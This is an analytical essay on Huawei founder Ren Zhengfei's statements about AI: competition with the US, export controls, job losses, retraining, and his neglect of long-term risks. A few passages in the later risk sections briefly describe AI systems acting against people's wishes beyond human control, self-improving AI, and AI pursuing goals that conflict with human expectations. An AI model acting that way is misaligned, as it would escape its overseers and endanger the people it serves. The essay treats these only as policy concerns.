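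The division also describes the United States incompletely. OpenAI was founded to build AGI, and Meta named a new laboratory after superintelligence in 2025, but both companies earn their money by selling AI for programming, office work and advertising. The Trump administration evidently wants applications too. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that large American organisations were slow to adopt AI, and proposed ways to speed them up.

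Adoption figures show no general Chinese lead. About 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, according to a survey reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users in China that June, or 36.5% of the population. The Chinese percentage includes children and old people, so the real gap is probably smaller, but China is unlikely to be ahead.

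But Ren was talking about factories, where China has a clearer advantage. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the US. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, but AI is easier to introduce in a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers to look after them. China seems to lead in automating heavy industry, and the US in everyday use of AI by individuals.

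Ren's argument depends less on the quality of each country's models than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A coal mine loses very little by using a model that is seven months behind. The delay would matter much more if AI systems began to speed up AI research, because the leader could then pull away. Ren's argument is therefore strongest if AI keeps improving steadily.

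### Openness, talent and American technology

Nothing in Ren's division requires one country to lose. The last question at the ICPC meeting came from a student in Singapore, who said that America "poaches" talent from all over the world and asked how China and Huawei planned to compete. Ren declined the premise. He said it was a good thing that talented people, including many young Chinese, went to the US, because they create technology there that everyone can use. His example was Google's Android system, which he credited to Google's founders, one of them born in Russia. (Google in fact bought the company that began Android, but it did make the system available to phone makers everywhere, Huawei included.)

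He added that American technology benefits humanity and that people should support its development. The US can make money from it only by selling it, and the countries that buy it improve their own industries. This was also an argument against export controls, although he didn't present it as one.

He was similarly relaxed about salaries. Meta had offered a few young researchers signing bonuses worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ren claimed that Chinese social media had barely reacted because young people in China no longer felt envy and would rather start companies with their friends and own the shares. He gave no evidence for this, and a lack of online comment is a weak sign of what several million young engineers want. But he admitted that China needs to attract people from abroad. In the Chinese text, he says that China is still slow in catching up with the US. In the English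 version, he says more tactfully that it "needs to hasten the pace".

Ren wants China to become more open, for historical reasons. He said that trains, ships and clocks came from Europe, and that after China opened its doors, foreign ideas mixed with its own without a clash of civilisations. He had made the same case in an interview with the People's Daily, where he also predicted, in more nationalistic terms, that China would "break through all blockades" to achieve its "great rejuvenation", a standard phrase of the Communist Party.

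Ren departs furthest from the official tone when he talks about technological self-reliance, which China's leaders treat as a goal. He told the visitors that Huawei does everything itself because it has "no other choice", and that a company relying wholly on itself cannot compete with rivals that draw on the whole world. The Chinese expression he used, 被逼无奈, means being forced into something and unable to help it.

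His sympathy for American technology rests partly on the doubtful claim that Washington has targeted mainly Huawei. He made the claim more strongly a year earlier, in October 2024, when, according to Fortune (2024), he told another group of ICPC winners that "99% of Chinese companies can collaborate with the U.S." That may be true of companies that make furniture or phone games, but it is misleading for AI, because the 2022 export controls restricted sales of the most advanced chips to all of China. The claim allowed Ren to describe the conflict as one company's misfortune, which is easier to reconcile with friendship between the two countries.

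### The thanks to Trump

Ren sounded more combative in October 2026, when two reporters from The New York Times interviewed him in Shenzhen. The newspaper published the interview on 26 November. Huawei's executives have named a gilded hallway at the headquarters the "Trump Corridor", after the president whose first administration tried to cut the company off from advanced chips. "Pass on our thanks to him," Ren told the reporters, as quoted by Stan. He said the pressure had made Huawei "a company of our own country". He also predicted that China would overtake the US in chips, which he called only a matter of time, according to 芯智讯's translation.

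The thanks were plainly ironic to some degree. Before the sanctions, Huawei was buying $2.5 billion worth of chips a year from Intel, and Ren told the Times that afterwards the company thought first about survival. The conflict was also personal for Ren, because Canada arrested his daughter Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at America's request in December 2018. She spent almost three years under house arrest. Two days before the interview appeared, a federal jury in New York convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud linked to Iran. Huawei rejects the verdicts. Ren had spoken to the reporters weeks earlier, so he was not responding to the verdicts.

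Ren's thanks can be reconciled with what he said in 2025, since someone can dislike being forced into self-reliance and later be glad of the results. His audiences also differed, as he was hosting students from more than 30 countries in 2025 and answering an American newspaper in 2026. His forecast about chips is harder to reconcile with his other views. If applications decide who benefits from AI, and American technology is good for everyone, it isn't obvious why China needs to overtake the US in chips. The most likely reason is that Washington can withhold American chips. The forecast also has no date, which makes it very hard to prove wrong.

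Ren's thanks imply that the controls backfired, and some Americans agree. Balbontin's *Backfire* (2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that Huawei is more innovative than it was before the US tried to choke its supply chain. It also says that American officials underestimated Chinese government support for Huawei and the company's ability to replace American parts, and that US firms lost sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the controls a "failure" (Fortune, 2025), but he had an interest in saying so, since Nvidia had just disclosed a $5.5 billion loss from restrictions on one chip. Better evidence is that Huawei and the Chinese government greatly increased their spending on replacing foreign technology. Huawei's annual research budget now exceeds $27 billion.

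DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, added to the doubts. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, notes that some observers took its strong performance as proof that chip restrictions could not hold Chinese AI back. But DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so R1 showed how much good engineers could do with limited American hardware, not that China could manage without it.

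Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the US National Security Council during Trump's first term, gave the Times a more mixed account. She recalled that officials had thought the restrictions might kill Huawei. The restrictions hurt the company badly and slowed it down, but it has since regrouped.

The case that the controls slowed Huawei is strong. In 2020 it sold a phone whose main chip TSMC made with a 5-nanometre process, then the most advanced in mass production. The best process SMIC offers Huawei in 2026 still fits fewer transistors per square millimetre. Huawei does spend more on research and make more of its own technology than it did in 2020, and Balbontin may well be right to call it more innovative.

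Both views can be right. The controls reduced the computing power China has now, but they also increased its efforts to do without American suppliers. Which effect matters more depends on how long the competition lasts. If AI takes "decades or centuries" to unfold, as Ren told the People's Daily, China has time to build its own supply chain, and the US may come to regret having prompted it. If American companies reach AGI within a few years, delaying China by that long could be decisive, even if it were certain to catch up eventually.

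## What he says about the risks of AI, and what he leaves out

The coach who asked Ren in November 2025 how soon AGI would arrive was also worried about jobs, and Ren spent most of his answer on jobs. He has discussed unemployment more fully than any other risk of AI, and he takes it more seriously than he did in 2019. He has said much less about dangers from AI systems themselves and has usually described them as decades away.

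### Jobs and retraining

In September 2019 Ren discussed new technology on stage in Shenzhen with two Western technologists, Jerry Kaplan and Peter Cochrane. According to Huawei's transcript (2019), the moderator raised the fear that AI will take people's jobs. Ren replied that AI would only create more wealth, and that a greater capacity to create wealth meant more jobs. Later he said people worried too much about AI's effects on employment, social structure and ethics.

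By October 2024 he had stopped promising more jobs. When a visitor at that year's ICPC meeting asked about the greatest challenge facing humanity, Ren talked about AI's pressure on employment. He told a Swedish visitor that AI "will certainly reduce the demand for human labor", according to Geopolitechs' translation of the meeting, *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei*. He said that people who lost their jobs would earn less and those still working would earn more, but that society would be rich enough to support the unemployed. He left the sharing of that wealth to governments and called the conflict between jobs and progress "not something we need to worry about".

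According to *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus*, he suggested in 2025 that China give laid-off workers education vouchers to pay for training, and turn unused schools and factories into vocational centres. In October 2019, as Huawei also recorded, he had already told Nordic journalists that China should learn from Denmark, where employers can dismiss workers fairly easily and the state retrains them. Companies would earn more and pay more tax, which the state could spend on training.

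Ren didn't mention an expensive part of the Danish system, unemployment benefit, which replaces up to 90% of previous pay for low earners. A voucher pays for the course, but workers still need money for rent while they retrain. Huawei has some experience of training people for new kinds of work. Ren said it had recruited more than 3,000 graduates from universities in remote regions and spent three years preparing them for jobs in chipmaking and precision manufacturing. But they were young and had degrees, so their success is little evidence of how well a 50-year-old coal miner could retrain.

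Ren used an example to show that the country could afford all this. If a factory with workers makes 100 units and an unmanned one makes 120 in the same time, there is more wealth, and the surplus workers can retrain for other jobs. He didn't say who would receive the 120 units. The table is based on the assumption that wages took half of the original output, and it excludes the cost of the machines.

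| | With workers | Without workers | Without workers, old wages still paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Workers receive | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Owner keeps | 50 | 120 | 70 |

Output rises by 20, but the owner's income rises by 70, because the owner also keeps the 50 that used to go to the workers. The owner could go on paying the old wages and still be 20 better off, so Ren is right that everyone can gain. But the owner has no reason to do so without a tax or a law, and if the machines cost more than 20, paying the old wages would leave the owner worse off than before. If the extra output pushes the price down by more than a sixth, the factory earns less than before and its customers get the benefit.

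Ren seems to have recognized the difficulty. He ended his answer by asking how people could share the wealth and how laid-off workers could find new jobs, and he described these as new challenges that "we need to address". This is a clear change from 2024, when he left them to governments.

Retraining is still a weak answer to the coach's question. It works if there are other jobs that people do better than machines. AGI could do many of the jobs that the vouchers would train laid-off workers for, and the unmanned mines and factories that Ren admires would eliminate much of the manual work.

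### The 70% figure

Ren also told the coach that AI had reduced software engineers' workload by about 30%, and that the reduction might reach 60% to 70%. He gave no source and didn't say whether he meant Huawei's engineers or engineers in general.

In August 2026 this became a forecast about jobs. 手机风向标, an account on the Chinese portal Sina, asked in a headline whether AI would replace 70% of China's software engineers, and attributed the figure to Ren's meeting with the power company Huaneng two days earlier. According to a note at the end, AI generated the article. In Huaneng's published account of the meeting, Ren talks about electricity, networks and cooperation. The 70% almost certainly comes from his remark about workload nine months before. The article also credits him with saying that AI would replace more than 80% of people in data entry, customer service and basic translation,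 but he said nothing like that at either ICPC meeting.

How many engineers lose their jobs to AI depends partly on demand for software. If AI removes 70% of the work in each program, the same engineers can write 3.3 times as much software, and they will all keep their jobs if demand grows to match. If demand doesn't grow at all, 70% of the jobs will go. With the 30% reduction Ren reported for 2025, demand would have to grow to only 1.4 times its old level to keep everyone employed. He said nothing about demand, so his figure isn't enough to work out how many engineers will lose their jobs.

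Ren then asked why unmanned operations weren't advancing faster, and answered that a stable society needed slower progress. Huawei sells systems for unmanned mines and ports, so he was recommending restraint in one of his company's own markets. He didn't specify a policy or a pace, and minutes earlier he had looked forward to coal miners being able to work in suits and ties. The government's "AI Plus" targets also show little restraint. Still, this is the clearest acknowledgement in his published conversations that AI can spread too fast.

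### The distant future

At the start of the November 2025 meeting, the host asked Ren about the future of AI and the problems people would have to overcome. Ren said Huawei works on the next three to five years. He left the question of how technology will reshape society over the next 10 to 20 years to leading visionaries and scientists, and the years from 2045 to 3045 to sociologists and anthropologists. He named Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, as their representative.

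Nobody in this scheme has the job of thinking about years five to ten. Ren was probably speaking loosely, but several heads of American AI companies expect AGI by then, if not sooner. Ren said a few minutes later he didn't know what would happen after the first five years, because AI was developing too rapidly.

Harari is also an odd choice for the period after 2045, because much of *Nexus*, the book Ren mentioned, is about the present and recent past. Harari describes how Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, and he warns that AI can already make decisions by itself. By treating Harari as a scholar of the distant future, Ren avoided having to say whether these warnings were right.

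The two men had already shared a panel on the technological arms race at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020. According to Zhang (2020), in *Ren Zhengfei at Davos*, Ren said he had read two of Harari's earlier books and agreed with them, but that people didn't need to panic about AI. His reason was that AI research "has boundaries" and depends on data, and that better AI within those boundaries would bring a lot of wealth. Zhang's short report doesn't explain what the boundaries were. In one of the two books, *Homo Deus*, Harari warns that AI could leave a large class of people with no economic use, and it is hard to agree with that and still see so little cause for alarm.

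Ren mentioned Harari again in October 2024, when a French visitor asked how young people could advance the frontier of research. According to Geopolitechs, he said Harari expects AI to produce a soul, and that Harari's books are about things two thousand years away. Then he asked, "If AI can recreate itself, what will happen to humanity?" He said he didn't know, but believed it wouldn't happen in the next 30 years. The world would still need people to create it, "just with fewer people involved".

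This is as close as Ren comes in these conversations to the risk of losing control, meaning that AI systems might act against people's wishes and nobody could stop them. But he conflated the question of whether AI could have a soul, or be conscious, with the question of whether it could build better versions of itself. A machine might do the latter without being conscious, so doubting that machines will have souls is no reason to dismiss the danger. Harari himself distinguishes intelligence from consciousness in *Homo Deus*, where he argues that the two are separating.

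Ren's 30-year forecast also deserves little weight. In 2019 he said the problems sociologists foresaw with AI were at least 30 years off. Five years later he was still saying 30 years, so the earliest date had moved from 2049 to 2054. His remark in 2025 that he couldn't see past the next five years further weakens the forecast. Some Chinese companies are already working on AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

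Ren was equally willing to wait on encryption. At the 2025 meeting, a student from the University of Toronto said that quantum chips could break all encryption software. Ren agreed that quantum computers would come, but said of the threat to encryption that "we will cross that bridge when we come to it". This is poor advice, because someone can record encrypted messages today and read them once a capable quantum computer exists. Replacing encryption across the world's networks also takes years, and the US standards agency NIST had already published its first standards for the replacement in August 2024. Ren said that waiting for fusion is no reason to put off today's work, and the same reasoning supports starting to replace vulnerable encryption now.

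### Rules, testing and misuse

Ren said the most about rules in the September 2019 discussion, where the moderator asked how governments should manage new technology. He wanted society to be more tolerant because people can judge an invention only after putting it into practice. He asked people not to obstruct AI out of "hypothetical panic" (假设的恐慌). He said innovators who cross a line also deserve tolerance because they will come back. His example was nuclear fission, which led to the atomic bomb but could also bring great benefits.

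Fission is a strange example. Governments license nuclear plants, and international inspectors check that countries don't divert the fuel to weapons. Without such controls, far fewer people would accept nuclear power. Trying things out first works only when the mistakes are small enough to correct, and people who fear advanced AI doubt that they will be.

Zhang Wenlin, who headed Huawei's strategy department, disagreed with him on the same panel. He wanted sociologists, scientists, regulators and technology companies to meet, and mentioned an international standards committee on AI that Huawei takes part in. Ren replied that such meetings would produce no result, however many people attended, and that it was better to let every flower bloom and let society judge the effects. Zhang Wenlin answered that the industry was making progress and needed a common framework.

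Ren supports some regulation. In the same discussion he called for a very strict privacy law in China, with severe penalties for people who steal or sell personal data, such as those who pass new mothers' details to milk powder companies. China adopted a personal data law in 2021. He also said that AI would certainly widen the gap between countries, and that the world should make rules under which rich countries help poor ones, for example with education. The international rules he proposed were meant to share AI's benefits, not to control its dangers.

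He also knew a good deal about safety inspections. He said that Britain and Germany had examined Huawei's network equipment more strictly than any other supplier's, and he wanted Europe to give every supplier the same "check-up" (体检). The following month he praised a European approach in which suppliers promise not to misbehave and auditors later check whether they kept their promise. Governments could treat AI models in much the same way, but Ren didn't suggest it.

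He said less about rules in his later conversations than in 2019. He did not propose international rules on AI at the two ICPC meetings or in the People's Daily interview. In all four conversations, he did not discuss testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, or people using AI for cyberattacks or weapons. When he told the People's Daily there was "no need to worry", he was talking about competition. These conversations are a small part of what he has said in public, so he may have covered these subjects elsewhere.

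### Modesty or self-interest?

A charitable explanation is that Ren is an engineer who keeps to what he knows. He calls himself an amateur in AI, and Huawei mostly makes equipment and industrial systems. His young visitors asked mainly about careers, research and their own countries. He also deserves credit for bringing up the pressure on jobs when asked about humanity's greatest challenge, since he could have chosen climate change or war.

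A critic would point out that Huawei sells AI chips and automation, and would sell fewer of them if governments became frightened of AI. Ren is also modest only some of the time. He calls himself an amateur when asked where AI is going, but he was confident enough to rule out the worst outcomes for the next 30 years. When the professor from Belarus wondered whether students might do better to work some things out without AI, Ren talked instead about cooling chips and how useful AI would be to Belarus.

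Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because someone who wanted only to sell chips and automation would be unlikely to predict a surplus of computing power or recommend slower automation. The charitable explanation fits more of what he has said, but it doesn't explain all his omissions, because some fall within the three to five years that he considers Huawei's own business. He told the ICPC visitors that AI can predict gas explosions, floods and collapses in coal mines. He didn't tell them how often the predictions are wrong or what protects the miners when they are, although as an engineer he is well placed to answer both questions.

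### Eric Xu and the *Qiushi* essay

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has spoken more directly about the risks of the most advanced models. He spoke to reporters at Huawei Connect in September 2026, the week OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. Executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei were calling for slower development. Xu said that American companies, with their massive computing power, may perceive a type of risk that Chinese ones cannot, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). Chinese developers may therefore need to speed up, he said, until they "could also feel the risks". He added that AI development had to be balanced with managing its risks.

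Xu may well be right that American developers see more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks so (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). But that doesn't mean China should hurry. Chinese developers can read what American companies publish about their failures and prepare before their own models become as powerful. If they are about seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, they have little time to do this, and speeding up would leave them less. Xu has the same commercial interest as Ren, although he also said that Chinese demand for Huawei's AI equipment was more than the company could meet.

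Ren's four conversations all predate Xu's argument, and nothing he said in them commits him to it. His call for slower progress doesn't contradict it either, since Ren was talking about automating workplaces and Xu was talking about building more powerful models.

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with a much darker view. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" of the kind I. J. Good had imagined, AI might come to pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and could endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's view. Four days later, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed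 on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

Neither the fears in the essay nor Xu's argument can be attributed to Ren. But AI rules were a politically safe subject in China well before the essay appeared. In July 2025, four months before Ren met the ICPC visitors, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. So political caution probably wasn't why Ren said nothing to the visitors about international rules.
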